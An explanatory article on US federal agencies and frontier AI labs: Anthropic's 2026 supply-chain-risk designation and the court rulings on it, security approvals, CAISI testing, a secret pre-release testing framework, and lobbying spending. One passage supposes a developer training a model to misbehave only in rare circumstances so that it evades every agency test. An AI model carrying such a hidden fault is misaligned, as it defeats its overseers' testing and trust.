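# Frontier AI labs and US federal agencies: lobbying, trust and designation as a security risk

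## The companies, the agencies and the dispute in outline

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Federal agencies buy and test the labs' models, write rules for them and, in some circumstances, can bar a company from government work. The labs lobby the agencies and Congress, and sometimes criticise them in public.

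In March 2026 the Department of War (DoW), the administration's name for the Department of Defense since September 2025, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The designation is a formal decision that a supplier's product could be used to sabotage or interfere with government systems, and it excludes the supplier from certain government work. Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, notes that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments. Anthropic was the first American company to receive it and, as of September 2026, the only one, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Anthropic challenged the designation in two federal courts, which reached opposite results.

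### What the labs supply

The product in most of these dealings is a large language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. A lab trains the model on very large amounts of data, from which it learns patterns in language. The model can then answer questions, write code or analyse documents. If it has access to other software, it can also work as an agent, carrying out a series of steps without a person directing each one.

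Developers do not fully control what training produces. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists as undisputed that such models can produce responses that diverge from their developers' goals, and that the risk grows when a model acts with little human supervision. Both sides of the Anthropic dispute draw on this fact. The company cites it as a reason to keep Claude away from certain military tasks, while the Department worries about what a developer it distrusts might do to a model whose workings outsiders cannot easily inspect.

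A lab can restrict its customers by technical means, such as training the model to refuse some requests, or through contractual usage limits, under which the customer agrees not to use the model for certain purposes. Anthropic supplies national security customers with separate models called Claude Gov. According to the district court, the usage limits on the Department of War's work with Claude were purely contractual, and Anthropic could neither enforce them through the software nor see directly how the Department used the model. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority at the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, put more weight on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude itself, which had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks that government users requested.

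### Federal bodies and their roles

The government's most familiar role is as a buyer. An agency may contract with a lab directly or get the lab's model through another company, such as a cloud provider or a prime contractor (the firm that holds the government contract and hires subcontractors to help with the work). DoW has used Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners since March 2025.

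The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models under agreements with the labs, focusing on capabilities relevant to national security. An agency that plans to use a model is more narrowly concerned with whether it works safely and well for the job. For instance, before DoW approves a new Claude model for operational use, the Department and outside cloud providers run their own security tests and evaluations without Anthropic's supervision.

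Congress passes statutes, the President issues directives to the agencies, and a department can set policy for its own contracts. Agencies can enforce rules through their purchasing, because the power to exclude a supplier is among the strongest they have over a company that wants their business. Enforcement can also go beyond procurement. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026.

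| Body | Role towards the labs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Department of War (the Pentagon) | Buyer, rule-maker for its own contracts, enforcer | In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth required an "any lawful use" term in every DoW contract for AI services |
| Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, within DoW | Buyer | In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million |
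| General Services Administration (GSA) | Buyer on behalf of other agencies | In August 2025 it announced an agreement with Anthropic to supply Claude Gov to all three branches of government |
| Department of Commerce, through CAISI | Tester | It examines frontier models under agreements with the labs |
| Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | Rule-maker for the agencies' own use of technology | In April 2026, by press accounts, it began to set up protocols for agencies to use Mythos, a new Anthropic model |
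| National Security Agency (NSA), within DoW | User of models for intelligence and cybersecurity | It began to deploy Mythos at about the same time, also by press accounts |
| White House | Rule-maker and enforcer | In June 2026 a presidential memorandum barred vendors from disabling or modifying a model that warfighters depend on without prior government approval |
| Congress | Author of the statutes | It passed the two supply chain laws at issue, in 2010 and 2018 |

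Different parts of the federal government do not always treat a lab the same way. On 17 April 2026, six weeks after the Defense Department designated Anthropic's products a risk, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, which Anthropic was then offering for defensive cybersecurity. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later counted these contacts against the government, which had submitted no evidence to explain them.

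### How an agency's decision reaches a court

Anthropic challenged the designation through two legal routes because DoW had acted under two statutes. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, is a defence procurement law. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and applies to agencies generally.

A challenge to the Section 3252 designation starts in a district court, the trial level of the federal system. The judge reviews the decision mainly on the administrative record, the file of documents that the agency compiles to show the basis of its decision. During the case, the judge may grant a preliminary injunction, an order that temporarily bars the other side from carrying out the contested measure. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California bound the agencies "pending final resolution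 of this action". Summary judgment is a final decision without a trial, which a judge can give when the parties have no genuine dispute about any fact that matters. Anthropic and the government both asked for summary judgment, and Parloff, who followed the hearing for the legal publication Lawfare, explained that each side wanted a final ruling on the papers alone.

Congress set a different procedure for challenges under Section 4713. A company that receives notice of an exclusion has 60 days to file a petition for review, a request that an appeals court examine the agency's decision directly. Only the D.C. Circuit may hear the petition. The company can also ask for a stay, an order that suspends the decision while the court considers the case. Judges deciding whether to grant a stay consider whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm in the meantime,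 whether the stay would injure the other side, and where the public interest lies. Three judges normally hear the petition. The losing party can then ask for a rehearing by the full court (*en banc*), in which the court's active judges decide the case afresh, but the court may refuse the request.

On 8 April 2026, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit refused Anthropic a stay but expressly left the merits of the case for later. The judges accepted that the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm and that its petition raised "novel and difficult questions". They refused the stay because, in their view, a financial risk to one company weighed less than a court's interference in how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

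### The Anthropic dispute, 2024 to November 2026

The dispute centres on two usage limits. Anthropic's terms forbade the Department to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI system itself picks and strikes a target. The Department wanted a contract that allowed every lawful use. Anthropic held that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. The government answered that decisions about lawful military operations belong to the President and the Department. In April, MeriTalk quoted Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche as saying that the military needed full access to any model built into its sensitive systems.

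The main events were these:

- **2024:** US defence and intelligence agencies began to use Claude. The terms for DoW contained both limits from the start.
- **Autumn 2025:** The Department asked Anthropic to remove its usage limits. Anthropic agreed to give up most of them but kept these two.
- **24 February 2026:** Hegseth met Amodei and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February, with a designation to follow if Anthropic did not agree.
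- **26 February:** Amodei publicly refused, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the access that DoW wanted.
- **27 February:** President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing six months for agencies such as DoW to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors any commercial activity with Anthropic.
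- **3 March:** Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under both Section 3252 and Section 4713. The company received notice the next day.
- **9 March:** Anthropic sued in the federal district court in San Francisco and petitioned the D.C. Circuit.
- **26 March:** Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, issued a preliminary injunction against the orders of 27 February and the Section 3252 designation.
- **8 April:** The D.C. Circuit refused to stay the Section 4713 designation.
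- **27 August:** Judge Lin gave summary judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims, set aside the Section 3252 designation and permanently barred most of the agencies in the suit from carrying out the orders.
- **25 September:** The D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation by two votes to one.
- **13 October:** Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case.

As of 20 November 2026, the Section 4713 designation was in force and the Section 3252 designation was not. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, published that day, Morse (2026) treated the request for rehearing as still undecided. Morse thought the full court was likely to take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and Anthropic could still lose even if the court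 agrees to rehear the case.

While the Section 4713 designation stands, Anthropic cannot supply the Department, and the Department's contractors cannot use Anthropic as a subcontractor on work for the Department. They may still use Claude in work for other customers. The ban Hegseth announced on 27 February was much broader and would have cut off all business between Anthropic and any company that works with the military. Judge Lin set that ban aside. Civilian agencies may also buy from Anthropic. Judge Lin's judgment does not entitle Anthropic to Pentagon business, and the Department can still lawfully choose another AI provider, as MeriTalk reported in August.

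Each court had authority over only one of the designations, so neither ruling cancels the other, but they conflict on the constitutional question. Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects. The D.C. Circuit majority found that DoW had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Department considered essential. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading Section 4713 as a law aimed at hostile states rather than at a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

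The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, may become the third court to rule. The government appealed Judge Lin's March injunction there, but the court put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit had decided. The appeal was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

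## What makes a lab an approved supplier

Federal agencies grant separate approvals for specific purposes, such as allowing a company to hold secrets or its service to process a certain class of data. No single approval makes a company a partner. Formally, a lab is a cooperative partner when it holds these approvals and lets the government test its models. Anthropic had nearly all of these approvals by August 2025, about six months before the designation.

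### Clearing the company

A facility security clearance applies to the company itself. A contractor needs one before it can work with classified information, and an agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, the part of DoW that vets contractors, then examines who owns the company, whether a foreign interest could control it, whether it has a record of lawful business, and whether its senior managers qualify for personal clearances. The process took 18 months for Anthropic and ended in a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A facility clearance has no set end date, but the agency keeps reviewing the company and can withdraw the clearance.

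The investigators vet a company's ownership, people and lawful conduct. They do not test software, so a clearance is no evidence that a model is accurate or hard to attack. A clearance is also limited evidence of what officials think about a company's contract terms. Anthropic's two usage limits were already in force when the agency granted the clearance, and the district court cited this to show that DoW did not then regard the limits as a security risk. The inference is reasonable, because a department alarmed by the limits would probably not have cleared the company, but the investigators may never have had reason to consider them.

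### Authorising the service

Before an agency puts its data into a cloud service, it must know that the service is secure. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) lets agencies share one security review instead of each running its own. An outside assessor tests the service against a list of controls, covering matters such as who can log in, how the service encrypts data and what the provider does after a breach. The review's level (Low, Moderate or High) reflects the harm that a breach could cause, and High involves roughly 400 controls. DoW adds its own scale, in which Impact Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified information and Level 6 covers information classified up to Secret.

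In June 2025 GSA and DoW authorised Claude for FedRAMP High and for Impact Levels 4 and 5, the highest levels for unclassified data. Such an authorisation lasts only while the provider keeps scanning for weaknesses and reporting what it finds.

These checks cover the accounts, servers and networks around a model, but not whether the model answers correctly or refuses a request. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude it was using refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and the district court found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or negligence.

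The Claude Gov models have fewer restrictions than the commercial product, which has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. In Claude Gov, a limited monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but it cannot change what the model does, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy for the Department's work was also looser than the commercial one, and as of January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

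The Department's own evaluation comes closer than FedRAMP to assessing whether a model is fit for use. Testers give each new Claude model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with that of other models and with human responses. However, they see only how the model behaves on the prompts they thought to try.

### Contracts and purchasing deals

Security approvals bring in no money by themselves. Under Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with DoW, the Department could spend up to $200 million on integrating AI, but the company was not guaranteed that amount. Legally, the agreement was a prototype "other transaction", which lets the Department try out a technology without following all the rules of ordinary procurement. Officials who make such an award judge whether the work would be useful and the price fair.

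Winning an agreement shows that an office wants the product. OpenAI received one in June 2025, and Anthropic, Google and xAI received theirs, with the same ceiling, in a single round in July, so the award did not set Anthropic apart from its rivals.

A government-wide purchasing deal is an even weaker sign of confidence. GSA negotiates the price and terms once so that agencies don't have to, but no agency is required to order. In August and September 2025, GSA made such deals with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI at introductory prices of a dollar or less. The government can also withdraw a product from these channels quickly. On 27 February 2026, the day of the President's order against Anthropic, GSA told agencies that USAi, its shared platform for AI models, would immediately suspend all of the company's models.

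Purchasing may involve more testing in the future. NIST, the Commerce Department standards institute that houses CAISI, lists a memorandum of understanding under which CAISI will help evaluate models for USAi when they are purchased.

### Admission to classified networks

For military operations, the most important approval is permission to run on the Department's classified networks. Anthropic had this permission well before its competitors. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, said in September 2026 that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model" and called this a mistake regardless of the dispute (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He argued that any single supplier might fall behind the others.

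The Pentagon quickly found replacements for Anthropic. OpenAI announced its deal on 27 February 2026, within hours of the break. At about the same time, the Pentagon reached a deal to run xAI's chatbot Grok on its classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*.

The Pentagon cleared a larger group on 1 May. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection, SpaceX (the parent company of xAI) and Oracle, which joined a few hours after the others. According to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026), OpenAI and SpaceX appear in both rounds because the Department already used their tools in military scenarios, and the May agreements extended that use to everyday operations.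 The German broadcaster DW reported that the new systems would go into networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7 for "lawful operational use", a phrase that reflects the contract term Anthropic had refused.

Half of the eight firms mainly sell cloud computing or chips, and Reflection is a start-up that makes openly available models. Admission is therefore hardly a judgment on how a frontier lab trains its systems, and it doesn't establish which model is best. Michael said that users of Maven, a military data platform, liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok faster than both. In Vincent's report, Michael gave no test results to support these remarks, and he had led the Department's side of the dispute.

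The formal record of the four labs that had all these dealings looks like this:

| Lab | DoW agreement worth up to $200 million | GSA purchasing deal | Classified networks | CAISI testing agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2025 | August 2025 | In use before the dispute; DoW was removing it in 2026 | August 2024, since renegotiated |
| OpenAI | June 2025 | August 2025 | February and May 2026 | August 2024, since renegotiated |
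| Google | July 2025 | August 2025 | May 2026 | May 2026 |
| xAI | July 2025 | September 2025 | February 2026, and May 2026 through SpaceX | May 2026 |

Until February 2026, the four differed mainly in that Anthropic had gone further than the others. Meta, the remaining large American lab, is on neither the May list for classified networks nor the list of testing agreements CAISI announced four days later.

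### How CAISI tests models

CAISI began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which signed its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. These were separate memoranda of understanding, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. They were signed in August 2024 and later renegotiated by CAISI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI and gave it a new role in June 2025. In the autumn of 2026 its name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses the President's preferred term for AI.

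NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published on 5 May 2026, describes how CAISI tests models. A lab gives CAISI access to a model before its public release, and often supplies a version with safeguards reduced or removed. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, evaluators can't learn what it could do for someone who got around the refusal. Specialists from other agencies can join the evaluation through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce, and some of the testing can take place in classified settings. CAISI also examines models after release. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

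The agreements are voluntary, and labs don't have to pass a test before they can sell. NIST says the agreements are meant to share information and encourage companies to improve their products. A testing agreement so far shows only that a lab is willing to let the government examine its model, not that the model did well. A test on a version without safeguards is also poor evidence about the version that customers receive.

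### The June 2026 order and the secret framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a second route for testing before release. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. Several departments develop a classified benchmarking process that measures how capable AI models are in cyber operations.
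2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to be a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building will fall into that class.
4. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

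The 30 days came out of a negotiation. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, notes that a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials had pushed for 14. The signed version also added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials to be consulted, but it leaves the central decision to an intelligence agency and does not mention CAISI.

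The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit. But the government keeps its powers under other laws, and in June, the same month, it used one of them to place export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The controls effectively took the models off the market, and the government then worked with the company to improve their security before they became available (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). In July the government worked closely with OpenAI ahead of the launch of GPT-5.6, and Google said that it had provided its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. A lab may decline to take part in the framework, but after June no lab could assume that it would then be free to release any model it liked.

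Outsiders cannot judge how demanding the framework is. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia reviewed a draft at the White House on 4 August. Those present agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), but the administration did not disclose the threshold for a covered model or the names of the trusted partners. The final version was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In the autumn the administration also declined to give key documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite a September agreement that followed a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

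Secrecy is plausibly justified for a benchmark that measures the ability to attack computer systems, because publishing the test could guide attackers or help a lab prepare its model for it. That reasoning applies less clearly to the criteria for choosing trusted partners. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote on X that the country could not regulate its most important technology with rules that were both secret and voluntary.

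On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia made further promises in a White House accord. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes these as voluntary commitments to AI safety practices. More than a month later, the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance, according to an Associated Press investigation of CAISI carried by ABC News (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

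### What CAISI publishes, and whom it answers to

In June 2026 the administration told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). The Associated Press's statement in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research is too broad. NIST's own list includes an assessment of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, and draft guidance open for public comment until February 2027.

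Reports on Chinese models have been quite detailed. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* puts that model about eight months behind the frontier. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written with CAISI's British counterpart, finds another Chinese model well below the latest frontier models at cyber tasks. Comparable reports on leading American models, which would help a buyer or a member of Congress judge an American lab, are no longer being made public. In August, members of Congress began asking why.

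The centre also has a small budget, $10 million a year or about one-eighth of the British institute's, and no permanent director. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months.

In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. The officials would report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage CAISI. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that CAISI staff now reported informally to a White House office.

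Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Other observers think that closeness to the President could bring the centre the influence and money it lacks. Both could happen. No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a result, but without published reports on American models, outsiders would have little chance of noticing. Under the June order, the NSA must also consult Cairncross before it decides which models count as covered, so the same official would help to run the testing centre and to set the threshold for the separate framework.

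### Two meanings of "trusted"

Officials use the word "trusted" in two senses. One refers to evidence about a product, such as an assessor's check of the service's controls or testers' measurements of what the model does. The other refers to confidence in a company's conduct, which means officials expect its managers to keep their word and put no hidden fault into the next model. Another team can repeat the product tests, but officials' confidence in a company can change after a single meeting.

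Most of the approvals described above provide evidence only about products. The exception is the facility clearance, which covers a company's record and managers. It is based on a long investigation with stated criteria, unlike an official's general impression of a company.

The district court in Anthropic's case noted that before 2 March 2026 the Department's record identified no potential supply chain risk from the company. In court the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings outsiders cannot inspect. The only factor specific to Anthropic that it relied on was trust, by which it meant the company's conduct, specifically its public criticism and what the government called its growing hostility in the press.

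An agency that depends on a developer's models for years still has a legitimate reason to care about the developer's conduct, including whether it is honest. A model trained to misbehave only in rare circumstances might pass every test the agency thinks to run, and each new model is a new product from the same developer. The evidence in the district court reduces this concern but does not remove it. Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a Claude model once the Department has deployed it, so a disloyal developer would have to hide the fault before delivery and get it past the Department's own tests. The administrative record contained no explanation of why those tests would fail to catch it. The D.C. Circuit majority also gave weight to the refusals that Anthropic openly trains into Claude, which are evidence about both the product and the company, because the company chose to train them.

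Federal offices can also judge the same company differently at the same time. In August 2026, Anthropic was among the companies reviewing the White House's plan for testing frontier models, while DoW was moving its classified work to other suppliers because it considered Anthropic a risk.

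## Lobbying and election spending

The labs also try to shape the rules under which agencies buy and test their models. They lobby members of Congress and senior officials, and they spend money on elections to influence who holds those posts. Lobbying and election spending have separate disclosure rules, and both leave a good deal unreported.

### What the law counts as lobbying

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 defines lobbying more narrowly than everyday usage, which covers any attempt to sway a government decision. Under the Act's terms, set out in the U.S. Senate's *Definitions*, whether a company must report a conversation depends on who hears it, what it concerns and how much of the speaker's working time goes into such conversations.

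The listener must be a covered official, which in Congress means a member or a member of staff. For the executive branch, PolicyRisk's *Definitions* lists the President and Vice President, people in the Executive Office of the President, senior appointees on the Executive Schedule (the pay scale for the top posts), generals and admirals, and some lower appointees in confidential or policy jobs. Secretary Hegseth and Under Secretary Michael are therefore covered. Career contracting officers and engineers who test models at CAISI usually are not.

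A lobbying contact is a spoken or written communication to a covered official, on a client's behalf, about a law, regulation, executive order or other government policy, the running of a government programme, or a nominee who needs Senate confirmation. A company whose own employees lobby for it counts as its own client. Running a programme includes "the negotiation, award, or administration of a Federal contract", in the wording CustomsMobile reproduces, so part of a lab's sales work is lobbying if the official it deals with is senior enough.

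An employee becomes a lobbyist by making more than one such contact and spending at least 20% of their working time over three months on lobbying, including research and preparation. A company must register once it employs a lobbyist and its lobbying spending passes a threshold, as Alliance for Justice's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Act Registration Threshold Increased* explains. The threshold is adjusted for inflation every four years. Since January 2025 it has been $16,000 a quarter for a company with its own lobbyists, according to guidance from the U.S. House of Representatives. An outside lobbying firm must register for a client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter.

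After registering, the company or firm files a quarterly report. The report gives one estimate of its lobbying income or spending, rounded to the nearest $10,000, and names the issues, the lobbyists, and the chambers and agencies they contacted. Lobbyists disclose political contributions on a separate form, according to *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* by GAO, Congress's audit office.

The Act exempts many communications that a layperson might call lobbying, including speeches and publications, testimony to a congressional committee, requests for a meeting, comments in a public proceeding, and written answers to an official who asked for specific information. Most of these leave a public record, but written answers to officials often don't.

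The Byrd Amendment, 31 U.S.C. § 1352, separately forbids a contractor to use federal money to pay anyone to influence an agency or Congress over a particular award. If the company pays an outside lobbyist from its own funds for that purpose, it must tell the agency. The law still allows technical experts to help prepare and negotiate a bid. Its text covers contracts, grants, loans and cooperative agreements but does not mention "other transactions", the type of agreement the labs made with DoW in 2025, so it is less clear that the law applies to those agreements.

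### Which conversations a company would report

Much of what passes between labs and agencies sits near the edge of the Act's definition:

| Communication | Is it a lobbying contact? | Would the quarterly report show it? |
|---|---|---|
| A chief executive negotiates a contract with a cabinet secretary | Yes | The agency and the executive's name appear only if the executive qualifies as a lobbyist |
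| A chief executive publishes an essay on AI policy | No, the Act exempts publications | No |
| A lab comments on a proposed rule in the agency's public docket | No, it is part of a public proceeding | No, but anyone can read the comment |
| A lab answers an official's specific question in writing | No | No |
| A lab briefs officials on a model before release | It depends on the officials and on what the lab asks for | Sometimes |

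The first case resembles the meeting of 24 February 2026, when Hegseth gave Amodei a deadline for accepting the Department's terms. They discussed a federal contract, and Hegseth is a covered official. But Amodei would count as a lobbyist only if such talks and the preparation for them took up a fifth of his working time over three months, which is unlikely for the head of a large company. For that quarter, Anthropic named seven lobbyists, none of them Amodei, and reported contacts with the House, the Senate and the White House Office, but not the Department of War. It could omit the meeting with Hegseth, its most important with the government that quarter, without breaking the rules.

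Whether a communication is exempt or reportable can also depend on its format. If an official asks a lab for specific information, a written reply is exempt, but a lobbyist who gives the same reply by telephone may be making a lobbying contact.

Briefings on unreleased models are harder to categorize. A lab that shows CAISI's technical staff how a model performs on cyber tasks is usually not talking to covered officials. If its lobbyist shows the same slides to the National Cyber Director and argues that the model should not count as a "covered frontier model", the conversation is lobbying. Even then, a classified briefing may be exempt, because the Act excludes contacts that a company cannot report without disclosing protected information.

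Executives can also advise the government by joining its advisory bodies. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg joined a White House advisory council on AI, alongside Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Oracle's Larry Ellison and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Advice given through a committee subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act is not a lobbying contact, even when it concerns the adviser's own business.

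### Spending since 2024

Anthropic's lobbying spending has grown the fastest among the labs. The company reported $100,000 for the first quarter of 2024 and $1.56 million for the first quarter of 2026, according to Legilist, which compiles the filings. Its spending then rose to a record $1.97 million in the second quarter. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). OpenAI spent more than Anthropic in the first quarter of 2024, $340,000 according to Ithildin, an anonymous research site, and reached $1.2 million in the second quarter of 2026.

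The figures for the first half of 2026, in millions of dollars, come from Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Tech Oversight, another advocacy group, republished those for the first quarter:

| Company | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | nearly 6 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Microsoft | 2.6 | about 3 |
| Anthropic | 1.6 | 1.97 |
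| Nvidia | 1.3 | 1.25 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The large technology companies still spend more than the specialist labs, but their totals have changed less. Meta spent $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025 (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025) and $5.9 million a year later (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). For the whole of 2025, Meta spent $26.29 million and Alphabet $13.10 million, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). These companies also lobby on privacy, trade, online safety and taxes, so only part of the money concerns AI.

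OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying between July and September 2026, 23% more than in the previous quarter and 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the news division of the Project On Government Oversight.

Counts of lobbying spending sometimes differ. POGO's growth rate implies about $6.1 million for the three companies in the second quarter, but the amounts in the table above add up to $4.4 million. POGO may have added the fees that outside lobbying firms report as income. A company that files for itself is supposed to include those fees in its own total, so adding them again would count them twice. POGO's growth rates are probably more reliable than its totals, provided that it counted the same way each time. Counts for Google also differ, with Axios giving $3.57 million for the second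 quarter, well below Issue One's figure for Alphabet.

Outside lobbying firms give a lab more people and contacts than its own staff can offer. Anthropic had paid Aquia Group $620,000, Tower 19 $220,000 and Continental Strategy $180,000 by the third quarter of 2025, according to Legis1. It also hired Fierce Government Relations and Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid before the end of that year. Ithildin lists DLA Piper, Akin Gump and Miller Strategies as lobbying firms for OpenAI. The six companies in the table paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, including 111 for Alphabet and 86 for Meta, according to Issue One. Thirty-one of the lobbyists worked at private firms that represented at least two of the six companies.

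The companies' lobbying topics reflect their different problems. After its break with the Pentagon, Anthropic added defence procurement and supply chain risk to its topics for the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the same quarter, OpenAI reported lobbying on copyright, cybersecurity, and cloud computing and infrastructure. Anthropic's spending was rising well before the dispute, from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.01 million in the third, so the dispute can explain only part of the increase.

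### Reading one of Anthropic's filings

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June, signed on 20 July, covers the first full quarter after the designation. The form requires a single spending figure, so readers cannot tell how much of the $1.97 million went on the Pentagon dispute and how much on other issues, such as chip exports or health care.

The rest of the form is organised by subject, and Anthropic ticked seven: computing, science, defence, health, consumer safety, energy and labour. It had to list specific issues under each, but entered almost the same long list for the first three, which makes the form look more detailed than it is.

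One entry in that list is "DOW Procurement, Supply Chain Risk and Acceptable Use Policy", the core of the dispute. The list also includes two Senate bills on military AI (the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act and the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act), the annual defence policy bill and several bills on chip exports. An AI National Security Safeguards Act appears without a bill number, perhaps because no member had introduced it yet. The report does not state whether Anthropic supported or opposed any of these bills, since the form does not require it.

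For the defence issues, Anthropic's lobbyists contacted the House, the Senate, the White House Office and the departments of Commerce and Treasury. Commerce and Treasury were new since the first quarter. The Department of War is again missing from the list, although its procurement was one of the topics. The two sides may still have been talking. Lawyers may communicate with a department about a lawsuit without making a lobbying contact, contacts by executives who are not lobbyists are not counted, and many Pentagon employees are not covered officials. The lobbyists may also have thought they had a better chance of changing the Department's policy through Congress or the White House.

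The last part of the filing names seven lobbyists but omits their earlier government jobs, which a company has to disclose only when it first lists a lobbyist. Older filings, compiled by Legilist, show that Justin Maturo was a special assistant at the Defense Department and then a congressional aide, Benjamin Merkel handled Senate relations for the White House, and Jared Powell was chief of staff to Representative McMorris Rodgers. Such people know how their former offices work and often whom to call, which the spending figure does not measure.

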